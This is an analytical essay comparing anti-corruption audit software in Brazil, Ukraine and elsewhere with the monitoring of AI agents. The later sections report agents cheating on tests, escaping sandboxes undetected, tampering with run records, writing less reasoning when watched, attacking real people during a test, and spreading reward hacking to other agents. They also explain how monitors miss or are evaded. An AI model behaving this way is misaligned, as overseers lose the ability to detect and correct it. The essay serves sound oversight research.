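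The saving from an alert is what the purchase would have cost without it, minus what it did cost. The contract shows the actual cost, but nobody observes what the cost would have been without the alert. An estimate of the saving also has to account for whether the buyer or an auditor would have caught the mistake without Alice.

The CGU separately counts "financial benefits", which include the R$18.4 million that Dantas and Martins report for three state technology firms in 2021. That sum came from changes to three tenders, one of which, for a modular data centre, accounted for R$16.5 million, or 90%. Outsiders can't check the amounts because the law lets state companies keep their estimates secret.

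Dantas and Martins calculate that the benefit would pay one auditor's salary for about 60 years. Reviewing all 17 alerts, most of them unfounded, took at most 119 working days. So the reviews were probably worth the auditors' time even if the true saving was a tenth of the recorded one. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building and running Alice, the buyers' time and any delay. It also counts everything the auditors achieved after reading the documents as a benefit of the software.

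### How the audit court counts

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, runs its own version of Alice. Menezes (2021), in *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção*, went through the tenders behind the court's reported benefits for 2017 to 2020, which add up to R$291 million. There were only about 30 of them. The court counted reductions in buyers' estimates and some or all of the value of cancelled tenders, and it's hard to find a consistent rule. These are four of the tenders from 2020:

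| Purchase | Estimated value | What happened | Counted as protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing services for a federal institute | R$7.5 million | Revoked | R$7.5 million (100%) |
| Food for an army logistics battalion | R$6.4 million | Revoked, with a later purchase | R$5.5 million (86%) |
| Food for an army regional command | R$12.0 million | Went ahead | R$3.6 million (30%) |
| Food and party snacks for a jungle brigade | R$31.1 million | Annulled | R$2.1 million (7%) |

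The institute presumably still needed printing, so the figure in the first row is almost certainly too high. The third row is puzzling because the court attributed the benefit to changes in the tender notice, but Menezes found no recorded change.

Some of the other cases do seem to have saved money. In 2017 an army school tendered for catering at 14 events a year, with shrimp canapés and a Japanese food station, for R$473,760. The school cancelled the tender two days after approving the winner, after the court objected. In 2018 an air force unit withdrew a tender for event equipment and cut its estimate from R$4.65 million to R$1.02 million. The estimate for renting a portable toilet fell from R$1,447 to R$300. The unit also changed some of the quantities, and bidders might have undercut the first estimate anyway, but the public very likely saved something.

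Menezes also searched the court's website for the names of the officials who had signed the tender documents. Only one tender, for office furniture at São Paulo's engineering council, had led to a case that could end in penalties for three officials. The search would have missed police investigations, and the court has little to punish when buyers correct a notice early. Still, Menezes had expected to show that Alice directly detects fraud and corruption, and concluded that the study had not done so. The study mostly found that Alice prevented waste, often from plain mistakes.

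Other totals for the same court are much larger. Rocha and colleagues cite R$3.8 billion in benefits for 2019 alone, 13 times Menezes's figure for four years. Their figure may include the full value of the tenders. TCU's *Acompanhamento de aquisições de bens e serviços de TI* (2023) covers 95 information technology tenders that auditors examined with Alice's help between April 2022 and February 2023. The auditors sent 42 e-mails and held 21 meetings, managers revoked or suspended 26 tenders, and the court estimated the savings at R$282.5 million. This is nearly as much as Menezes's four-year total, but it covers only 11 months and one type of purchase. The court may have become more effective or counted savings more generously.

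The CGU's recent figures jump similarly. Its preventive audits from 2024 covered purchases worth R$25.57 billion, and the completed ones saved R$257 million, according to the Jornal Panorama Minas. For 2025, CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* credits Alice with contributing to 70 financial benefits worth R$2.98 billion, almost 12 times the savings from the completed 2024 audits. "Contributing" could mean that Alice found the problem, or that it sent an alert about a tender the auditors were already reading.

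The Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts projects potential savings from Alice 360 by assuming that 5% of the R$107 billion it considers at risk could be saved, or about R$5.4 billion a year. This projection does not measure what the software has achieved.

### Claims from other countries

Kazakhstan's government reports that redflags.ai has saved $86 million, but Salazar doesn't say how that figure was calculated. Datanomix, the company behind redflags.ai, also built a tool for the country's prosecutors that led to the cancellation of 505 illegal tenders in 2021. They were worth $331 million, but this is again the value of cancelled tenders rather than a measure of money saved. A result from 2010 is more persuasive because money was actually paid back. The financial police used the company's data to open 120 criminal cases and recovered $77 million, although they might have recovered part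 of it without the data.

In the Dominican Republic, the share of tenders with a single bidder fell from 63% in 2020 to 60% in 2023, and the authorities barred more than 60 suppliers in 2023. The red flags were one of several reforms in those years, so we can't tell what they contributed. Salazar also credits Italy's digital oversight with savings of around €935 million a year in the health sector. That oversight includes much more than the red-flag tool, which Italy launched only in 2022.

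### What follows a finding in Ukraine

A finding can be followed much further in Ukraine, because most of the steps appear in Prozorro. The figures cover all checks, but indicators prompted only 169 of those that auditors began in 2022.

A purchase continues while auditors check it, so the buyer can sign the contract before they finish. Once they publish a violation, the buyer has five working days to correct it, object or explain why correction is impossible. The buyer can also go to court within ten working days. Kuts traced the 7,870 checks from 2022 that found a violation:

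| What Prozorro showed later | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violation fully corrected | 2,010 | 26% |
| Partly corrected or not corrected | 42 | 1% |
| No record of correction, tender cancelled or failed | 692 | 9% |
| No record, contract signed, buyer appealed | 979 | 12% |
| No record, no appeal, contract completed | 2,230 | 28% |
| No record, no appeal, contract signed but not completed | 1,881 | 24% |
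| No record, no contract yet | 78 | 1% |

The total is slightly too high because some checks cover several lots with different outcomes.

Kuts concludes that the 2,230 findings in the fifth row had no effect on the purchase. The share of such findings was similar in 2021, at 29.5%. Some buyers may have corrected the problem without anyone recording it, and in other cases auditors may only have told the buyer not to repeat a minor mistake. But that leaves open why auditors used more than 2,000 checks a year on violations that were trivial or that they found too late to correct.

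Auditors do stop purchases. For 2022, the audit service reported 1,311 cancelled tenders worth UAH 7.9 billion and 1,281 terminated contracts worth UAH 6.7 billion. These amounts are again the values of the purchases, not savings. In 2021, with similar numbers of cancellations and terminations, the service reported price reductions in only five cases, worth UAH 98,900.

Ending a contract is a drastic remedy, and courts often reject it. Buyers appealed against 10.85% of the findings on tenders announced between October 2022 and April 2023. Kuts found 48 appeals that courts had decided by July 2023, and buyers won 33 of them at first instance. In 27 of the 33, the auditors had demanded an end to the contract. Judges ruled that there had been no violation, that the violation had done no harm, or that the remedy was disproportionate. If buyers won the same share of all appeals, courts would overturn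 about 7.5% of all findings. The true figure may differ, since these were the cases that courts decided fastest.

Officials rarely pay a fine. In 2021 the audit service fined 402 people a total of UAH 2.07 million across all its procurement checks and inspections, and collected about half. In 2022 it fined 153 people a total of UAH 620,500. One reason is that auditors need an official's birth date, address and tax number to impose a fine, and buyers avoid handing these over. Another is that the time limit for fining a minor offence is generally two months from the day it happened, and auditors begin many checks after the contract is signed.

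The 2021 numbers give a rough idea of the deterrent. Auditors checked about 4% of the lots they were allowed to monitor. About 5% of their findings led to a punishment, with an average fine of about UAH 5,150. An official who broke a rule could therefore expect to pay:

0.04 × 0.05 × UAH 5,150 ≈ UAH 10

If auditors doubled their checks, the expected fine would rise to about UAH 20. Officials may worry more about losing the contract or facing a criminal case, but criminal cases are also rare. In 2022, the audit service's procurement inspections led to 74 criminal investigations, and only a quarter of those inspections had followed monitoring.

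### Audits that changed behaviour

The best evidence that oversight reduces corruption comes from Brazil's municipal lottery audits, which used no risk score. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with others that were getting their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action about 20% more likely. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from the risk of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

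Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, studied the threat of an audit. In 2009 the CGU randomly selected 120 municipalities and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their chance of an audit from about 5% to 25%. The share of local purchases with irregularities was roughly 15 percentage points lower than in municipalities under the ordinary lottery. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of basic health care or in compliance with Bolsa Família's rules.

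The lotteries make it hard to attribute the Brazilian results to differences between the municipalities. But auditors measured the outcome in both studies, so some of the measured effect may come from officials learning to hide irregularities better. Audits can also have side effects, as in Chile, where they pushed officials away from auctions.

These results suggest that audits with consequences reduce corruption. They don't show that scoring does, because a score alone doesn't send auditors to a town hall or refer a case to a prosecutor. In principle, a score could make audits a stronger deterrent. Under a lottery, a mayor who steals is no more likely to be audited than one who doesn't, but a good score would direct audits toward the mayor who steals. This would deter officials only if auditors followed the score and officials believed that they did. A score with known blind spots could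 even weaken deterrence, because officials would know where they were unlikely to be caught.

Alice's history also suggests that the software achieves little on its own. The CGU opened it to all auditors in 2015 but left its use up to each department, and by 2018 it had fallen into disuse. Rocha and colleagues report that the CGU considered the technology adequate and blamed the lack of a mandatory standard process. The large reported benefits began after the CGU redesigned the process and linked the alerts to its audit system. Extra staff can't explain these benefits, since the CGU's workforce shrank by 28% between 2012 and 2020. But the CGU also added new checks to the software at the time, so the new process may not explain all of the benefits.

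The tax experiment in Senegal had a comparison group, but its results did not favour the score. For procurement, the CGU could test Alice by withholding a random tenth of its alerts for a year and comparing final prices and later investigations in the two groups. Auditors could still find the withheld tenders in other ways, so the difference would show what Alice adds to ordinary oversight. Little oversight should be lost, because auditors already leave most alerts without a recorded analysis. The trial would have to be large, because one data centre can account for 90% of the recorded savings, and the result of a small trial would depend mostly on which group included such a tender.

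## How are AI agents monitored today, and where does the comparison hold?

Published figures on the monitoring of AI agents also lack a control group, and there are fewer of them. One of the few sets comes from OpenAI, which monitored its internal coding agents for five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of runs (a run is an agent's work on one task from start to finish). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, reserved for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which an agent steadily pursues a hidden aim.

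### What a monitor reads

Each agent run leaves a log, the equivalent of a procurement file. It contains the agent's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program, and their outputs. Most leading models also write out some reasoning before they act, called the chain of thought, which a developer can store in the log.

Another language model then reviews the log. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one frontier AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, alongside traditional security software. Some monitors receive only the actions or only the reasoning, according to the technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

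A monitor's output is much like a procurement alert. AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its own tests. It labels both whole runs and individual actions, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. OpenAI's monitor assigns a severity level. An alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). OpenAI's moderate-severity alerts went to staff who handle safety oversight and security incidents.

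OpenAI's monitor checked agents' actions after they happened, though the company hoped to make it fast enough to check them beforehand. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people outside the test. In response, AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them, as it reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

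Companies that rent a model often see less of its reasoning than its developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what vendors offered in May, according to their documentation. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered more, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A bank that runs thousands of agents may therefore have to judge them mainly by their actions. This is a handicap, because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform those with access only to actions.

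### A thousand alerts

OpenAI's figures imply a maximum false-positive rate, at least for moderate alerts. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million. If each conversation counts as one run, no more than one run in 20,000 triggered an alert, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.005% even if every alert was wrong. At Alice's rate of about 13 alerts per 100 purchases, OpenAI would have had more than 2.5 million alerts, but its reviewers got only about nine per working day.

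A low number of alerts can mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI has some evidence against the second explanation, since its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they hadn't reported. But employees can report only what they notice. If an agent took a forbidden shortcut and hid it well from its user, the case would be missing from this test, much as undetected bribery is missing from court records.

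The share of alerts that were correct is also unclear. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke agents into misbehaving. Those alerts show that the monitor can recognise the behaviour, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a group that evaluates models, gives another reason for cautious optimism. In 25 of its incidents, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. The list has the same weakness as the employees' reports, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on it.

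AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives. It also estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. AISI doesn't give the resulting error rates, but it treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### How often do agents cheat?

The base rate of cheating differs greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The test uses 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

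The table combines Gray Swan's own pages with further results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
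| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Suppose a monitor performs as well as the invented procurement software from earlier, which detects 70% of wrongdoing and flags 10% of clean cases. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, would be 92% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 38% with Gemini 4 Neon and 5% with GPT-6.2 Astra. An operator who switched from the first model to either of the others would see precision fall because the agents did wrong less often, even though the monitor was just as accurate. An operator can change models in an afternoon, far faster than a government could replace all its officials, so last month's precision may be useless as a guide.

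These rates come from test scenarios, so they shouldn't be read as rates in ordinary use. But cheating is evidently not a rare accident, since all the models AISI tested attempted it in cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4.

The amount of cheating found also depends on how thoroughly the logs are checked. NIST, the US standards institute, used software to search old test logs for cheating and had people check every successful case the software reported. This should keep false accusations rare, but NIST warned that the software could still have missed cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) puts NIST's rate for the Cybench benchmark at 0.3% of logs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518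 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, agents passed 41.5% of the time, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Agents therefore cheated successfully in about 15% of these runs, some 50 times NIST's rate. The two studies used different runs, so missed cases may not explain the whole gap, but they would matter even if they explained only a small part of it.

The figures here also depend on what counts as misconduct. An agent that looks up the answer to a test has broken a rule, but showing that it harmed anyone or meant to deceive takes more work. OpenAI's count of zero at the highest severity and Gray Swan's 62.8% are probably both correct measures of different things.

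### When the reasoning stays unwritten

Monitors have relied heavily on the chain of thought, which is becoming less informative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) concluded, partly from 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, AISI's tests showed that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

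One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six. A model that can do that much work without writing it down could presumably also plan fairly complicated misconduct the same way.

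AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without being told to. As recently as March, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were poor at controlling their reasoning, which it saw as good news.

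In an AISI test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so watching actions alone still works for some of the behaviour that would worry an operator most.

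In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what affects how easily a model can be monitored through its written reasoning. They used two stand-ins for this, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models can do more without written reasoning as the base model gets better at predicting text, which researchers measure by its perplexity (lower is better), and some changes in architecture add to this ability. Control over what a model writes can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

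This result is uncomfortable because developers can lose the signal without doing anything wrong, since better text prediction is a central aim of the first stage of training. Ukraine's indicators failed in a similar way when the government introduced a new type of tender. The forum writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better prediction weakens the signal in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and wants every frontier lab to publish its own figures.

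Developers report the same trend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with their own run records and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they successfully tampered with it.

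### When reviewers can't keep up

Software development gives an idea of what happens to human review as agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted twice as many completed code changes per engineer. The company met that target in ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Each reviewer's load also doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

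The rates at which developers later reversed or fixed changes stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention. But these rates include only faults that someone noticed, and the company was looking for bugs, not for agents that exceeded their instructions. Developers might never reverse a change that works but also gives an agent access it shouldn't have.

Reviewers who expect few errors may also look less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up. When the researchers told reviewers the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookup, and the wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. The reviewers were apparently language models, since the experiment used a prompt, so this is better evidence about automated monitors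 than about human reviewers. Across the whole experiment, every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so reviewers missed errors because they hadn't looked up those lines.

### Where the comparison holds

The basic problem is the same for auditors and for operators of agents:

| | Public procurement | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3.5 million purchases in Ukraine in 2025 | Tens of millions of runs at OpenAI in five months |
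| Human review | Nearly 11,000 checks in Ukraine in 2025 | About nine moderate alerts per working day at OpenAI |
| What known cases leave out | Corruption that nobody reported | Misconduct that nobody noticed |

Whether OpenAI's reviewers have enough time depends on the monitor's threshold. If it flagged 1% of 20 million runs, they would get 200,000 alerts in five months and would have to ignore most of them, as the CGU's auditors seem to do.

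Finding out the truth takes a lot of work even with a complete log. In AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people in nine of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Investigators knew what it had done, but to find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in late October, reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. After three months of work, it was still debatable whether the model was confused or had found a convenient excuse.

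Rare misconduct also makes clean records hard to trust. If a share *q* of unflagged runs is bad, the chance that a reviewer finds no bad runs in a random sample of *n* is roughly e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *q*. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about that many clean audits before anyone decides that a task needs no review. To show that fewer than one run in 20,000 is bad, reviewers would need about 60,000 clean audits.

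Agents also change their behaviour in response to rules, sometimes by breaking a different rule. Kouremetis's strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more often under stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles the shift from auctions to direct purchases in Chile, except that most of the agents' cheating disappeared.

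### What operators can do and auditors can't

Operators can give an AI agent the same task many times to measure how often it misbehaves, but nobody can rerun a tender to measure how often a mayor favors a cousin. Järviniemi and colleagues could run Mythos 5 through the incident repeatedly, change one detail and compare the results. They also tested other companies' models. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 50, an operator should expect about four cases in 200 repeats. An operator can also run the same task with and without the monitor, which provides the comparison that the procurement figures lack.

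Operators can also test a monitor by planting cases, as researchers did with Ukrainian food prices. Operators can give an agent an opportunity to cheat, or insert a bad action into a log, and see whether the monitor flags it. Here too, the test covers only misconduct that someone has imagined. *Counting the Bandages* cites research by Kumar and colleagues showing that tests with planted defects can overstate detection rates. The paper's own attempt to check against natural errors failed because the sample contained none.

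The biggest advantage may be being able to stop an action before it takes effect. A cancelled tender can leave a hospital without supplies for weeks, but software can hold a command for a few seconds while a monitor checks it. If the alert is false, the operator has usually lost little. The less an operator loses to each false alarm, the lower it can set the threshold without needing more staff. Too many interruptions would still make agents useless. The advantage also applies only to monitors that work in real time, which OpenAI's didn't.

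### What makes agents harder to monitor

Officials differ in their motives, habits and fears, but copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and therefore the same flaws. If 1,000 agents each misbehave independently on 1% of days, reviewers get about ten cases a day. If the agents instead share a flaw that affects all of them on 1% of days, the average is the same, but reviewers may see nothing for three months and then face 1,000 cases at once. Real agents fall somewhere between, because their tasks differ and their output is partly random.

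Misconduct can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

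A monitor can correctly detect a cheat and still fail to stop it from spreading if other agents can still see the rejected work. Seeing an accepted cheat also had a lasting effect. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

Speed is the obvious difference, but it is easy to exaggerate. An agent can delete a database in seconds, while Alice's preventive audits last eight days. But in the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The operation lasted several days (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026, *Suspicious Minds*), so even a slow monitor would have had time to raise an alarm.

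The monitor may also share the agent's blind spots. A human auditor and a corrupt contractor think about a tender differently, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent could accept the same bad excuse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions for monitoring that must all hold, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. A monitor can fail to do so because it is weak or because it colludes with the agent. Using a different company's model should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from several providers.

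Finally, models often suspect that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, but it makes planted cases and reruns, the operator's best tools, harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test would probably behave better than usual, so tests would understate the risk. The July incident suggests they could also overstate it, because Mythos 5 often reasoned that its victims were simulated, and a model that believed this might be more careful in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which seems right because the victims in July were real people.

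### Does an agent game its monitor?

An agent can come to avoid a monitor without deciding to, unlike an official who deliberately lowers an estimate to stay under a limit. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 training runs and the monitor detects 70 of them. The developer penalises those 70 and unknowingly rewards the other 30. Training makes penalised behaviour rarer and rewarded behaviour more common. If it removed only the cheating that the monitor could detect, the agent would still cheat in 30 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor's detection rate would fall from 70% to zero.

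Developers can create this pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning could become uninformative, including training against a monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grade. Its experiments add another cause, badly specified rewards. Pressure on the final answer alone may be enough to make the reasoning uninformative, because the same model writes both.

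The closest human parallel is probably the Chilean official who stopped using auctions after an audit. The official wasn't hiding anything, but the audits still changed what the auditors could see.

Some behavior looks more deliberate. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. But written reasoning is a poor guide to why a model did something. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's agents may have planned to write less when watched, or training may have happened to reward the habit.

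The cause determines which defences can work. Keeping the rules secret may slow down an official, or an agent that reasons about its monitor. Secrecy does nothing against training pressure if the monitor's verdict feeds into the reward, because training will find the gaps whether or not the model has seen the rules. Penalties also work differently on an agent, which has no salary to lose and usually no memory of the last audit. Yet Kouremetis's warning of automatic failure was part of the instructions that cut cheating by about three quarters, so the threat of a penalty may influence an agent that will never experience it. But the instructions also spelled out what was forbidden, and the experiment can't show which part worked.

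## What does the procurement record suggest for monitoring many agents?

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, and one run in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 80% of the harmful runs and 1% of the clean ones, and staff can review 500 runs a day. The monitor produces 80 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, a precision of 0.8%. If staff pick 500 alerts at random, they will find about four of the 100 harmful runs. The monitor will miss 20 of the others, and nobody will open the alerts for the remaining 76 or so.

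The company could hire more reviewers, rank the alerts better, or have a second monitor re-examine them before a person does:

| Change | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Harmful runs that reviewers find per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9,999 | 4 |
| 1,000 reviews a day | 80 | 9,999 | 8 |
| Ranking that puts half of the right alerts in the top 500 | 80 | 9,999 | 40 |
| Second monitor, unrelated errors | 64 | 100 | 64 |
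| Second monitor, partly shared errors | 68 | 2,575 | 13 |
| Second monitor, identical errors | 80 | 9,999 | 4 |

Doubling the staff would double the number of harmful runs found, and reading every alert would take 20 times the staff. With better ranking, the existing staff would find ten times as many harmful runs. The company would get the same result by raising the monitor's threshold until only those 500 alerts remained. The monitor's detection rate would then fall from 80% to 40%, even though reviewers would find far more harmful runs.

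### When the second monitor repeats the first one's errors

The last three rows assume a second monitor exactly as accurate as the first, and an alert reaches a person only if both monitors flag the run. They use a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, for how often two models make the same mistake:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

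Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean runs and the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both flag the same clean run 0.01% of the time, or 100 times a day. With ρ = 0.25, this happens 2,575 times a day, about 26 times as many. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' written verdicts on false statements. The errors of agent monitors may be more or less correlated than that.

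A common suggestion is to use monitors from different model families. In one test, this lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. The models made so many mistakes that they often accepted the same false statements by chance. Correlation matters much more when errors are rare. In the example, the same drop would cut shared false alarms from about 3,660 a day to 2,670. That reduction is worth having, but it still leaves five times as many as the staff can read.

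Anthropic runs a system of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each risky action, and a second stage reasons about the actions it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If the example's alerts fell in the same proportions, 71 right alerts and 470 wrong ones would remain, and reviewers would find about 66 harmful runs a day. Both stages read the same input, so a second check can help even without new information. However, the miss rates come from only 52 real cases and describe single actions, not whole runs.

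A second stage that sees only alerts can't recover the 20 runs that the first monitor missed, and a human reviewer may not recover them either. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, each with one permission prompt swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. The testers did worse on the 116 commands that the classifier missed, blocking six (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. They were approving prompts in the middle of other work, and someone whose whole job is review would probably do better.

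### Why random checks can't measure the misses

Now suppose the company's staff also read 50 unflagged runs a day, drawn at random, and find nothing wrong for a year. After 18,250 clean runs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6 in 10,000 unflagged runs (3 in 18,250) are harmful. But that limit is higher than the rate of harmful runs overall, which is only 1 in 10,000. Even if the monitor caught nothing, staff would have about a one in six chance of finding no harmful runs in a year.

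Random audits work well when failure is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff still understand research that AI helped to produce. It calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If only 1 in 10,000 pieces of work would fail, the same chance requires about 46,000 audits. The proposal relies on warning signs when failures are rare, but keeps some audits random or spread evenly across departments so that trends remain visible.

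Testing with planted cases takes much less work. If the company creates 200 harmful runs and mixes them in with the runs its monitor checks, it can measure an 80% detection rate to within about six percentage points. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute framework for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), suggests also planting known failures in the reviewers' queue, some of them taken from past activity, and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

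Planted cases may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a planted T and told them the answer afterwards. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it was planted. An operator who plants only cases of deleted files therefore shouldn't expect reviewers to get better at spotting leaked passwords.

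The other method is to check the runs that could do the most damage. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged runs each day could move money or delete production data. If all 50 daily checks came from this group, a clean year would show that the monitor misses fewer than two bad runs a day in this group, but it would provide no evidence about the other 980,000 or so.

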